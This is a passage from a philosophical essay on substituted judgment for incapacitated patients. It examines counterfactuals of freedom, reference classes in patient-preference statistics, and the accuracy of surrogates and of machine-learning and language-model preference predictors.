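This proposal explains why some completions are unacceptable without claiming that exactly one is correct, but it will not settle a family quarrel. Suppose that Ruth's fear of dialysis had been well founded, so that her last competent state was a respectable one. Her siblings might both imagine her respectfully, her sister picturing Ruth as she was last year, refusing dialysis, and her brother picturing Ruth as a headmistress of 45, accepting it. Both would have the right attitude, and the doctors would still not know whether to start dialysis.

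### Whether a complete description would be enough

Suppose the family and the doctors have agreed on all the conditions. They will imagine Ruth at 76, with the values she held then. She has slept well, is not depressed, and knows what dialysis involves and what the stroke has done to the actual Ruth. On a quiet Tuesday morning, a doctor she likes asks her what she wants. These conditions still leave open whether there is a fact about what she would say.

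Theologians argued over a question of this form in the 1580s. The Jesuits, following Luis de Molina, held that many human actions are free in the sense that nothing logically or causally determines them. They also believed that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and called this *middle knowledge*. Their favourite evidence was a biblical story in which David, hiding in the city of Keilah, asks God whether King Saul will come for him and whether the citizens will hand him over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and there is no siege. The Jesuits concluded that God knew a counterfactual about a free choice, namely that Saul would have besieged the city if David had stayed.

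Adams asks what could make this counterfactual true. A prediction can be true because the predicted event happens, but this siege never happened. David's staying does not logically imply a siege, and it could not have forced Saul to attack, because then Saul would not have acted freely. That leaves Saul's intentions and character. But a free person can change his mind or act out of character, so these support only the weaker claim that Saul would *probably* have besieged the city. Adams remarks that this is enough for a prudent David to act on, but the Jesuits wanted God to know what definitely would have happened.

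The Jesuit Francisco Suárez objected to this move, arguing that to say Saul would probably have attacked is just to say, with some hesitation, that it is true that he would have. Adams replies that the probability belongs inside the conditional, so the claim is that if David had stayed, there would definitely have been facts, including facts about Saul's intentions, that made a siege probable.

Adams also doesn't think that possible worlds can turn "probably would" into "would". A world where Saul attacks may fit his character better than one where he holds back, but that isn't enough to make it the nearest world. If it were, nobody would ever have acted out of character in a situation that did not arise, and we firmly believe that people sometimes would have. Likewise, Ruth's sister may know her character perfectly and still be entitled to say only that Ruth would probably have accepted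 the trial.

Some claims about free choices do seem certain. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who defended middle knowledge, imagined a mayor who accepts a bribe of $35,000 and surely would also have accepted $36,000. Adams agrees, but says this is because the mayor actually took a bribe and a bigger one would not have put him off. Surrogates sometimes have evidence of this sort. If Ruth had refused dialysis on Monday and had her stroke on Tuesday, her sister could be confident that Ruth would still have refused if a different doctor had asked. But this confidence rests on an actual decision, and surrogates mostly need substituted judgment when there isn't one.

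Adams finds another example more troubling. If he had asked his butcher for a pound of ground beef, the butcher would certainly have sold it to him, although he never asked. Adams considers three explanations:

- There was a minute chance of a refusal, which we normally ignore.
- The butcher's character and habits would have caused him to agree, so he would not have been free in the Jesuits' sense.
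- His character would have made his agreement certain without causing it.

Adams thinks the third is the least plausible, because he cannot see how character could make an action certain without causing it, but he admits he is not entirely satisfied with the others.

The second explanation might appeal to someone who thinks that all human choices have sufficient causes. On that view, a complete enough description of Ruth and her surroundings, together with the laws of nature, would settle what she would say. But no description a family could agree on would be nearly that complete. "Rested, well informed and asked on a Tuesday morning" fits an enormous number of possible states of Ruth's brain. If the decision is close, she may accept in some of these and refuse in others. To choose among them, the family would have to specify her brain in impossible detail, and they could not copy that detail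 from the actual Ruth, because the stroke has damaged her brain.

Adams's critics think he gave up too easily. Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, replies that Adams has not shown that counterfactuals of freedom must be false, while admitting that he has not shown that they can be true. *Hasker on Divine Knowledge* (1992) defends the view that states of affairs in the actual world make these counterfactuals true or false. Suárez held that each possible person has the property of being someone who would do a certain thing in a certain situation, and that nothing else about the person explains why. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, offers a similar modern view, in which primitive facts about what would have happened make counterfactuals true. Hájek, who rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*, traces the idea to Molina's followers.

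Primitive facts about what Ruth would choose would answer the doctors' question, but the answer might not be worth following. If Ruth's sister defers to Ruth's hypothetical choice because it expresses Ruth's values, her reason holds only if those values explain the choice. Suppose Ruth's values leave the decision evenly balanced, and a further, inexplicable fact makes it true that she would have refused. Her sister could not discover this fact by learning more about Ruth, and it is hard to see how obeying it would help Ruth.

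### Chance and character

Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, reaches a broader conclusion than Adams without assuming anything about free will. His simplest example is a coin that nobody ever tosses. He argues that if the toss would have been a matter of chance, it is false that the coin would have landed heads, even if the chance of tails was only one in a million.

Hájek borrows two stories from Stalnaker to show that the problem is more than ignorance. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, but a thief runs off with it before they can see how it landed. One says heads and the other says tails, and one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker says neither claim is true. Hájek goes further and calls both false rather than indeterminate. A surrogate whose mother told her decision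 only to a friend who has since died is in the first situation, while one whose mother never decided, and could have gone either way, is in the second.

It is tempting to reply that a very high chance is good enough. Hájek's answer extends the difficulty that Jonathan Bennett's proposal had with the bag of numbered balls, and it applies neatly to dialysis. Suppose we count "she would accept" as true whenever the chance of her accepting would be above 98 per cent. Imagine that a competent Ruth decides separately about each session, and that each time, independently of the others, she has a 99 per cent chance of accepting. Then:

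1. She would accept the first session, she would accept the second, and so on for every session.
2. Over two and a half years there are 390 sessions, so, putting these claims together, she would accept all 390.
3. The chance of her accepting all 390 is 0.99³⁹⁰, or just under 2 per cent. The chance of at least one refusal is therefore just over 98 per cent.
4. By the same rule, she would refuse at least once, which contradicts step 2.

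Raising the cut-off only makes the required series longer. Hájek concludes that no chance short of certainty makes a "would" claim true. He still thinks most of the "would" claims people ordinarily make are *assertable*, meaning appropriate to say even though they are false. Ruth's sister could then properly tell the doctors that Ruth would accept the next session. But if substituted judgment measures what makes a decision right, she needs the claim to be true.

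Other philosophers have tried to save the truth of such claims. Mellor (2018), in *Chances and Conditionals*, denies that chances falsify counterfactuals. He argues that an event can have a chance even though hidden factors determine the outcome, and that some counterfactuals are not falsified even if nothing determines it. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B*, states the truth conditions of counterfactuals in terms of conditional chance, the chance of the consequent given the antecedent. Williams (2007) revises Lewis's account of which worlds are close to deal with cases where the consequent is very probable but not certain.

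When it is nearly certain what a person would decide, the reason is usually their character. Consider a woman who nursed both her parents through years of dialysis and told her children for two decades, always for the same reasons, that she would never have it. Her surrogate can vary the imagined scene and see whether the answer changes. She would refuse in the morning or the evening, whether the doctor was brusque or kind, and whichever option the doctor mentioned first. Adams would still insist on "almost certainly would refuse". A defender of substituted judgment can accept this and reword the standard, so that the surrogate should make the decision the patient would almost certainly have made. The change loses very little, because nobody would treat this woman against her known convictions just because people occasionally surprise us.

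Character can be stable without settling the decision at hand. Ruth was fond of her family, hated being a nuisance and disliked making decisions, and none of this changed much in fifty years. Her dislike of decisions suggests fairly clearly that she would have put this one off, but her sister cannot put it off for her. Ruth's affection for her family and her dread of being a nuisance favour opposite choices about the dialysis.

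Improving the imagined conditions also makes it harder to rely on Ruth's character. Almost everything the sister knows about Ruth's decisions comes from years when she was depressed. The further the sister moves the imagined Ruth from those years, the less evidence they provide about what that Ruth would do. The only other evidence may be a few decisions from her forties, which she made as a headmistress with cancer, not as a retired woman thinking about life after a stroke. So the completion with the best moral justification may be the one where Ruth's actual character does least to determine what she would want.

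### When adding detail helps

Hájek distinguishes chance from imprecision as reasons why a counterfactual may fail to be true. A surrogate can remedy imprecision by describing the imagined situation more fully. For the man who feared needles, she needs a moral reason to imagine him calm rather than frightened, but once she has specified that he is calm, she may well find that he would definitely accept the antibiotics.

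Adding detail removes chance only if the detail guarantees the outcome. Suppose the family has agreed on a description, and under it Ruth would still have an even chance of accepting the trial. Her sister could add that a song Ruth loved was playing on the radio when the doctor came in, and that it made her want to live. The imagined Ruth then accepts. But nothing about the actual Ruth makes the song a more faithful detail than a nurse's remark about old people wasting hospital beds, which would have led her to refuse. By choosing the song, the sister makes the decision herself and attributes it to Ruth.

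Correcting the neighbour's story about pain may also change the answer, but the sister could have defended that correction before she knew which way it would make Ruth decide, since almost nobody wants a false belief to determine their treatment. She can't defend adding the song in the same way, because she added it only because it gave her an answer.

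## Why the average of other people's preferences does not settle the question

Ruth's sister could look at what other people decide instead of inventing details about Ruth. If most 76-year-old patients with failing kidneys and a recent stroke refuse dialysis, perhaps Ruth would too. This approach looks even more useful for John Storar, whose life gave no evidence of what he would have chosen if competent. Two replies that Nagasawa rejects rely on it. One is that any competent person would have had Storar's transfusions stopped, and the other is that the normal average person would have.

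### Any competent person and the average person

Nagasawa rejects the claim about any competent person because the case was so controversial. That inference is a little hasty, since the judges disagreed about whether a mother may refuse transfusions for her son. A judge could deny her that power and still want to refuse blood himself if he had Storar's cancer. The claim is still implausible, because dying patients who understand their situation differ over how much treatment they will accept for a few more weeks of life.

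A defender could save the claim only by refusing to call anyone competent who chose differently, but competent people can make unusual choices.

Agreement among 99 per cent of a population does not settle the question either, because the remaining 1 per cent may include a whole community. Almost every devout Jehovah's Witness, for example, would refuse a life-saving blood transfusion that almost everyone else would accept.

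The reply about the average person needs more than one premise:

1. The normal average person with Storar's cancer would have the transfusions stopped.
2. If Storar were competent, he would be a normal average person.
3. Therefore, if Storar were competent, he would have the transfusions stopped.

Nagasawa grants the first premise for the sake of argument. The reply as he states it omits the second premise, and there is no evidence for or against that premise.

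The second premise is doubtful if "normal average" means agreeing with the majority on most things that matter, because few people agree with the majority on everything. If 70 per cent of people hold the majority view on each of ten unrelated questions, fewer than 3 per cent hold it on all ten. A competent Storar would probably have been unusual in some way, perhaps in his attitude to medicine. If "normal average" means only that he would have agreed with the majority about these transfusions, the premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

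A more careful defender would claim only a probability. If 70 per cent of competent people would refuse the transfusions, it may seem 70 per cent likely that a competent Storar would. This version treats him as someone picked at random from a population rather than as the average person, so the defender has to say which population.

### Which people to count

Walter, a hypothetical patient, is 79. He belongs to a strict church and has used a wheelchair since he had polio as a child. A stroke has left him unable to make decisions, and he has no family and left no instructions. His doctors want to know whether he would accept a long-term feeding tube. They have a survey in which 10,000 competent adults said what they would want in his condition.

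| Group | Number surveyed | Would refuse the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 70% |
| People over 75 | 1,000 | 85% |
| Members of Walter's church | 1,000 | 40% |

Walter belongs to all three groups. This is an example of the *reference class problem*, in which a person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the frequencies do not show which group to use.

The doctors could try the narrowest group, church members over 75. Suppose the survey included a hundred of them. The table does not show how they answered. Since 150 of the over-75s would accept the tube and 400 of the church members would refuse it, the hundred could all have accepted or all have refused. The doctors look up their answers and find that 55 would refuse. But only three of the hundred have, like Walter, used a wheelchair since childhood, and a majority of two out of three is hardly evidence. If the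 doctors keep adding facts about Walter, they will end up with a group that contains only Walter, whom they cannot ask.

This narrowing fails almost immediately for Storar, because no competent adult shares his disability, which is the fact about him most likely to matter. The surrogate therefore has to use figures for people without the disability.

Doctors can face the same problem with real statistics. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, Sharadin (2019) discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old black man who has no family or friends and whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. One of his doctors has read that black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether Mr T would therefore want a feeding tube and a tracheostomy. Sharadin argues that anyone who answers from statistics must first decide which facts about a patient to use and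 how much weight to give each.

Some facts about a person seem wrong to use even if they predict well. Suppose people who prefer American football to basketball also tend to make different choices about dying. Most people would still object to a doctor using their taste in sport to make a life-or-death decision for them, though they might not mind the doctor using their religion. Sharadin would also leave out preferences that rest on a false moral belief, such as a domestic abuse victim's belief that she deserves to suffer. He doubts that any data could show that religion should always count, say, three times as much as ethnicity.

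A statistician could reply that the right facts and weights are the ones that best predict what people say in new surveys. This is reasonable if accuracy is all that matters, but it would include the taste in sport among those facts. Several models may also be equally accurate overall but give different predictions for Walter.

Sharadin thinks reasonable people will keep disagreeing about such models, so he suggests giving the reasonable models equal weight and treating their predictions as independent evidence. In Walter's case, a doctor who starts at 70 per cent and adjusts for the predictions of 85 and 40 per cent in this way arrives at about 62 per cent. But 55 per cent of the people who share both his age and his church would refuse. The figures differ because the calculation assumes that age and religion affect choices independently, which is not true in this survey. Although 62 per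 cent is a fair compromise between the two models, it is not necessarily the right figure for Walter.

Suppose that everyone still agrees to go by age. The 85 per cent is then the chance that a person over 75, picked at random, would refuse. Two very different populations could produce this figure. In one, 85 people in every hundred have firmly decided to refuse and the other 15 have firmly decided to accept. In the other, everybody wavers, and each person would refuse on 85 occasions out of a hundred. Whether Walter would refuse has a definite answer only if he is like the people in the first population.

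A survey that asks each person once cannot distinguish these populations. *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons* (Kim, 2014) puts the reliability of people's preferences about future medical decisions at only 60 to 80 per cent, so real populations probably contain both sorts of people.

### Betting on the majority

Someone can use population figures as the best available guide to what Walter would choose without claiming that they reveal his choice. A *base rate* is how common something is in a population, and a *credence* is a person's degree of confidence in a claim. If a surrogate knows that Walter belongs to a certain group and knows nothing else relevant, it is reasonable for her credence to match the group's base rate.

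Sharadin's earlier article, *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018), gives an example. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient should think it equally likely that he prefers the first of two treatments, prefers the second, or is indifferent. If the doctor then learns that the patient is a 34-year-old unmarried man with a degree, and that 90 per cent of such men prefer the first treatment, she should be 90 per cent confident that he does too.

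Following the base rate also reduces the expected number of mistakes. Suppose 70 of a hundred patients would refuse a feeding tube, but their doctors cannot tell which 70. Withholding the tube from everyone would go against the wishes of 30 patients. Tossing a coin for each patient would go against the wishes of 50 on average, and giving the tube to 30 patients chosen at random, to match the population, would go against the wishes of 42 on average.

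Defenders of preference prediction rely on comparing it with other ways of deciding for incapacitated patients. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Use of a patient preference predictor to help make medical decisions*, start from the fact that the usual way often gives patients treatment they would not have wanted. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that no method can provide certainty about a patient who cannot answer, so it is sensible to compare the available methods and use the best. It would be unfair to reject a statistical model for being uncertain when relatives are uncertain too.

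This is a good argument. If Walter's doctors knew only his age, they would be foolish to ignore the 85 per cent refusal rate for his age group. But they cannot decide from a credence alone, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that withholding the tube from someone who wanted it is three times as bad as giving it to someone who did not. Withholding it is then the better choice only if the chance of refusal is above 75 per cent. The figure for Walter's age group is above that threshold, but the figures for the whole population and for his church are not. So whether he gets the tube depends on which reference class his doctors use. Sharadin leaves the threshold open, and thinks it plausible that it varies with factors such as how ill the patient is and whether there are other ways of deciding.

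When the doctors withhold the tube from all hundred patients, they also wrong a particular group, the 30 who wanted it. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German doctors, notes that prediction has limits for patients whose preferences are unusual for their age or gender. The same goes for patients whom the data represent poorly, for example because they are migrants.

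### When there is nothing to be right about

Counting 30 mistakes means assuming that each of the hundred patients would definitely accept or definitely refuse. Suppose instead that 60 would definitely refuse, 20 would definitely accept, and the other 20 are like the 80-year-old man who says yes to a feeding tube in one nearest world and no in another. If a survey makes everyone choose yes or no and those last 20 split evenly, it will show 70 per cent refusing, although only 60 per cent definitely would.

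Withholding the tube from everyone is then right for 60 patients and wrong for 20. That is still much better than giving everyone the tube, so a hospital has a reason to use the base rate. But there is no fact about what the remaining 20 patients would have chosen, so neither decision matches their choice, and more accurate predictions would not help them. The argument in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* is about what nobody can know for sure, so it supports using statistics only for patients for whom there is a fact about what they would have chosen.

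Edgington's approach offers a way around this because it requires only the probability of a refusal across the relevant worlds. The surrogate wants to know how one person chooses in those possible worlds. A defender could use the base rate to estimate that probability, but the base rate describes how different people choose in the actual world.

Most other people's preferences can be the opposite of what someone with settled values would want if competent. A devout Jehovah's Witness may live in a town where 98 per cent of people would accept blood, yet refuse it in nearly all the nearest worlds where she is competent, because she holds the same values in all of them.

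The comparison works better for Storar. His possible competent lives branch off at birth, so they might differ in faith, work and luck about as much as the lives of other boys born in the same place at the same time. What those boys chose as grown men could then be a very rough guide to what his competent counterparts would choose. It would be rough partly because his counterparts would all have the same parents, unlike the other boys, and partly because it is unclear how anyone could count possible worlds the way we count people.

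Suppose that the average does describe the nearest worlds in which Storar is competent, and that 70 per cent of those men would have the transfusions stopped. Then Storar has them stopped in about 70 per cent of these worlds and continued in the other 30 per cent. Because the worlds are equally near, neither Lewis's rule nor supervaluation makes it true that he would have had them stopped. The average would then show that there is no determinate answer, although the defender brought it in to show that there was one.

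### Deciding from statistics alone

A separate, moral objection applies even when the prediction is correct. Suppose Walter would refuse the tube, and his doctors withhold it because 85 per cent of people his age would refuse. They have done what he would have wanted, but for a reason that has little to do with him. John (2018), in *Messy autonomy*, finds it troubling to rely on preference predictors when a life is at stake. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* attributes to John and Sharadin the objection that a predictor cannot appreciate the reasons and values behind a patient's preferences.

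Sharadin compares this unease to a puzzle in law. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99 per cent of the blue buses in her city and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says that the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. If the witness is right four times out of five, it is still about 96 per cent likely that the Blue Bus Company owned it. A civil court only needs to find this more likely than not, yet most American courts would not hold the company liable. Raising the company's share to 99.9 per cent would not change that, because lawyers want evidence about this particular bus. Evidence that consists only of such frequencies is called *naked statistical evidence*.

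He then imagines that you have written an advance directive refusing palliative care in exactly your present condition. The hospital's ethics board overrides it because 99.94 per cent of people like you want such care, and concludes that you must have been mistaken about your own preferences. Nobody proposes doing this. People do sometimes make such mistakes, so the override might even make you more likely to get what you want, but many people would still feel that the hospital had wronged you.

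Sharadin offers two explanations. The first is that the hospital violates your autonomy by treating your preferences as a product of your age, sex and education, when you formed them for reasons. The second is that the hospital only seems to violate your autonomy. Suppose he has learned that listeners to National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, tend to prefer wine to ale, so he brings wine to dinner with a host who listens to it. If he says only "I know you listen to NPR", she may take offence, because he seems to imply that her taste is just a by-product of her listening habits. If he adds that he wanted to bring something she would like and was going by what listeners tend to prefer, she has nothing to complain about. He is inclined towards the second explanation, because outside causes influence every choice to some degree, and if any such influence destroyed autonomy, almost nobody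 would be autonomous. He does not claim to have proved it. He concludes that anyone who worries about naked statistics in court should worry about them in hospital too.

But the wrong in the hospital example may come from overriding a decision rather than from using statistics. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite Buchanan and Brock's point that an advance directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who writes one makes a decision as well as leaving evidence of her preferences. So the hospital would also wrong you if it overrode your directive because your wife and brother swore that you secretly wanted the care. The example gives a strong reason not to override decisions, but little reason to avoid statistics for a patient like Walter, who never made one. The wine example is also a more favourable case for using statistics than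 Walter's, since the host can say that she would rather have had ale.

A more direct version of the objection limits which facts a surrogate may rely on. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. The model might correctly predict that a patient with those habits would refuse. But the prediction would not be based on anything she believed or valued, so Marchegiani thinks it would lack the justification that respect for her autonomy requires.

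A defender could reply that relatives generalise too. A daughter who infers from her father's dread of hospitals that he would refuse an operation is relying on what she knows about people who dread hospitals. But her father might have given his dread as a reason, whereas nobody would give a takeaway as a reason for refusing life support. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* takes from O'Neil a test that reflects this difference. A prediction may use only information that the patient would see as properly connected with his preferences, or at least would not reject. Walter might well accept his doctors using the figure for his church and object to their using the one for his age. His own attitudes would then help to choose the reference class, though the figure would still describe other members of his church.

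Those who care only about getting the right answer can reject this restriction. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* argues that it is useful to know whether Grandpa wants treatment even if nobody understands why. That is true if Grandpa had a view. The moral objection hardly applies to Storar, because he never had any reasons about medical treatment that the statistics could overlook. But if he stops the transfusions in some of the nearest worlds where he is competent and continues them in others, there is no right answer to predict from the statistics.

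## What studies of surrogates and preference predictors measure

Researchers have often tested how accurately relatives and computer models predict what patients would choose. An incapacitated patient cannot supply an answer to check the predictions against, so researchers ask people who are still competent.

### The standard experiment

To test how well surrogates predict preferences, a researcher recruits pairs of people, such as a man and the wife who would decide for him. The man reads about an illness that would leave him unable to make decisions and says which treatments he would want. His wife separately predicts his answers, and her score is the percentage she predicts correctly. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares this design to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which spouses guess each other's answers, and argues that it has distracted researchers from how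 surrogates actually make decisions.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler 2007) quotes a typical scenario. A major stroke has left you in a coma, you have needed a machine to breathe for several months, and you will probably never wake up. What would you have said if your doctor had asked whether to revive you should your heart stop? Taken literally, this asks what someone in a coma would have told a doctor, which is the same puzzle raised by Brother Fox's respirator. People presumably ignore the puzzle and say what they now want doctors to do if they ever end up in that state.

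Shalowitz and colleagues had already reviewed 16 studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they have to absorb medical facts while distressed.

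*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about dementia and similar conditions, reports a median agreement of 71 per cent (range 33 to 100). In one study it covers, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted better than those who had not, and another study linked earlier discussions to higher accuracy. However, *I Wish I Knew* summarises research in which such discussions only made surrogates less likely to say that they did not know.

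Some researchers have scored "I don't know" as a prediction that the patient would want treatment, because doctors normally treat unless someone refuses. Johansson and Broström call this a confusion. If a daughter says she has no idea and her father turns out to want the treatment, the researchers count her answer as a correct prediction, though she made none. This scoring also hides the uncertainty of surrogates who have a good reason for it, such as a daughter who knows her father well and thinks he could have chosen either option.

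### Why 70 per cent can mean very little

In the earlier example, 70 of a hundred patients would refuse a feeding tube and 30 would accept it. A program that prints "refuse" for everyone is right about 70 per cent of them, although it contains no information about any of them, and it is wrong about all 30 who would accept the tube. A program that correctly identifies 50 of the 70 who would refuse and 20 of the 30 who would accept is also right about 70 patients, but it can to some extent tell patients apart. A score of 70 per cent therefore does not show whether a program can do this.

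Real surrogates can do worse than such a program. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* describes 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered treatment for a stroke. The patients chose between tPA (a drug that dissolves blood clots) and alternatives. The right-hand column is calculated from the study's counts.

| Choice | Surrogates' predictions | Always predicting the majority's answer |
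|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% correct | 97.5% correct |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% correct | 90.5% correct |
| tPA or a standard randomised trial | 74% correct | 78.5% correct |

Five of the 200 patients would have chosen no treatment over tPA, and the surrogates identified only one of them. The comparison is a little unfair because the surrogates did not know how the other patients had answered, although a hospital with a good survey would know.

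Researchers often correct for lopsided answers with a statistic called *kappa*. If *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the choice between tPA and no treatment, 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted "yes" 97.5 per cent of the time. Randomly assigning those predictions to patients would have produced agreement about 95.1 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Observed agreement was 96 per cent, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In a fourth scenario, about a more flexible kind of trial, kappa was −0.02. These kappas make the surrogates' overall accuracy less impressive than it sounds, though they agreed with the patients 76.5 per cent of the time across all four scenarios.

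### Predicting from other people's answers

If relatives predict a patient's wishes no better than the majority's answer does, doctors might as well use a rule based on the majority. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a deliberately crude rule, based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if he has at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that he doesn't want it otherwise. They applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies. Where a scenario described the prognosis only in words, the rule predicted acceptance if the description was hopeful and refusal if it was gloomy.

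The rule, which considers only the patient's prognosis, was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates who had known the patients for years were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. Shalowitz and colleagues think both scores were high because these scenarios were easier than most.

The *patient preference predictor* that Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 would add facts about the patient. From the description by Funer and Hempeler, it would work as follows:

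1. Researchers survey a large number of competent people. They record age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, education, religion and similar facts, as well as health, attitudes and relevant experiences, and ask what treatment each person would want in various scenarios.
2. A statistical model works out which characteristics go with which answers.
3. When a patient loses capacity, doctors enter his characteristics and medical situation, and the model estimates how likely he is to want each treatment.

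Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the estimate. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or a strong one, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think the estimate conflicts with the patient's values. The stronger the default, the more the patient's treatment depends on the choice of reference class, that is, on which facts about the patient the model uses.

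Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, present what they call the first proof of concept for a predictor based on machine learning. They trained three models to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, a long-running study of older people. One model used demographic facts, one used information that a hospital would probably have in its records, and one used richer information about each person's preferences.

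Starke and colleagues tested the models by fivefold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. The highest average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models predicted the answers more accurately than the participants' partners did.

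How good 70.6 per cent is depends on how many people wanted CPR. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 1,430 people in the Swiss part of the same survey, 58.6 per cent of whom wanted it. If the prototype's participants divided in about the same way, a program that always predicted "yes" would have been right about 59 per cent of the time. The best model would then have added 12 percentage points and removed more than a quarter of the errors. This modest improvement suggests that the model had learned something about who differs from the majority.

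The same score of 85 per cent would be poor on another of the survey's questions, which asked participants to imagine that an accident, a stroke or a heart attack had left them incapacitated and very unlikely to recover their mental capacity. Of those whom Vilpert and colleagues studied, 92.2 per cent would forgo life-prolonging treatment, so a model that always predicted refusal would be more accurate.

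Another weakness of the CPR question as a test is that respondents must imagine that their heart or breathing has stopped without being told how healthy they were before it happened. Vilpert and colleagues suggest that many respondents thought of their present health, which was mostly good. In other studies that specified terminal cancer or advanced dementia, most people refused CPR. A healthy man of 65 may therefore want resuscitation if he collapses on the golf course but not if he collapses in a nursing home ten years later. Even if his survey answer is predicted correctly, his family won't know from it which situation he had in mind.

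### A language model of one patient

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) opens with the case of S, a married woman of 26. Six months after a cardiac arrest, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She never put her wishes in writing, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. Earp and colleagues propose software that would learn from S herself, whereas a population-based predictor would rely on what similar young women say.

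Earp and colleagues would start with a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They would then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, here S's emails, blog posts, social media and medical records. People could also answer questions about medical scenarios in advance, or make choices in experiments designed to bring out their values, and could say how much weight each source should have. Doctors could eventually ask the model whether S would want them to continue the feeding, and it would write an answer. Earp and colleagues compare it to a "digital psychological twin".

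When *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* replied to critics in April 2026, a detailed prototype of the predictor it defended had not yet been finished and tested. The paper cites Starke and colleagues' results as encouraging, though their models learned from survey data instead of a person's own writing. It also cites a study by Park and colleagues, in which a language model used interviews to predict people's preferences, attitudes and values.

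Earp and colleagues put that model's accuracy at about 85 per cent, and say that this approaches the consistency with which people answer the same questions two weeks apart. This could mean either that the model matched 85 per cent of people's answers or that it was 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. If people repeated 80 per cent of their own answers after two weeks, a model that was 85 per cent as accurate would match only 68 per cent of the original answers (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68), which is what relatives scored in the 2006 review. On either reading, the benchmark is what people say when asked again. Earp and colleagues assume that success with other kinds of preference will carry over to medical ones, but agree that researchers have to test this.

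Marchegiani, who gives the figure as 84 per cent, adds that Park's team put the interview transcript into the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, so the model could refer to the transcript when it answered. Years of emails would probably not fit into a prompt, and Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to be less accurate because it would have to rely on what it retained from the texts during training.

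### Preferences about situations and hypothetical preferences

All these scores compare a prediction with what a competent person told a researcher. Broström and Johansson (2009), in *Surrogates have not been shown to make inaccurate substituted judgments*, argue that this is the wrong comparison. A man who says he would never want to live on a ventilator has an actual preference about a hypothetical situation. A *hypothetical preference* is one he would have if things were different, and he may never actually have it. The experiments record actual preferences about hypothetical situations, but the substituted judgment standard refers to a hypothetical decision.

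Broström summarises their argument in four steps:

1. The decision that the standard refers to never takes place, so nobody can observe it and check a surrogate's prediction against it.
2. The usual wording of the standard leaves out the decision conditions. Once someone fills them in, the standard may refer to circumstances very unlike those of a person answering a questionnaire.
3. The right conditions are in fact the improved ones that Broström favours, in which the patient is better informed and more reflective than people usually are when they answer questionnaires or make decisions.
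4. For all that the studies show, surrogates may be better at identifying what the patient would decide in those conditions than at predicting what he actually says.

They conclude that no study of this design could ever show that surrogates fail to meet the standard.

The Swiss survey illustrates the third and fourth steps. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports that older people who overestimated how many patients survive CPR were more likely to want it. Suppose a man ticks "yes" because he has seen CPR work nearly every time on television. His wife, a retired nurse, knows that he hates undergoing unpleasant treatment for a small chance of success, and predicts "no". Researchers would mark her prediction wrong, but would mark a machine-learning model's prediction of "yes" correct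 even though it reproduces his mistake. If he would have refused CPR once he knew the real survival rate, his wife was right about the decision that Broström and Johansson think matters.

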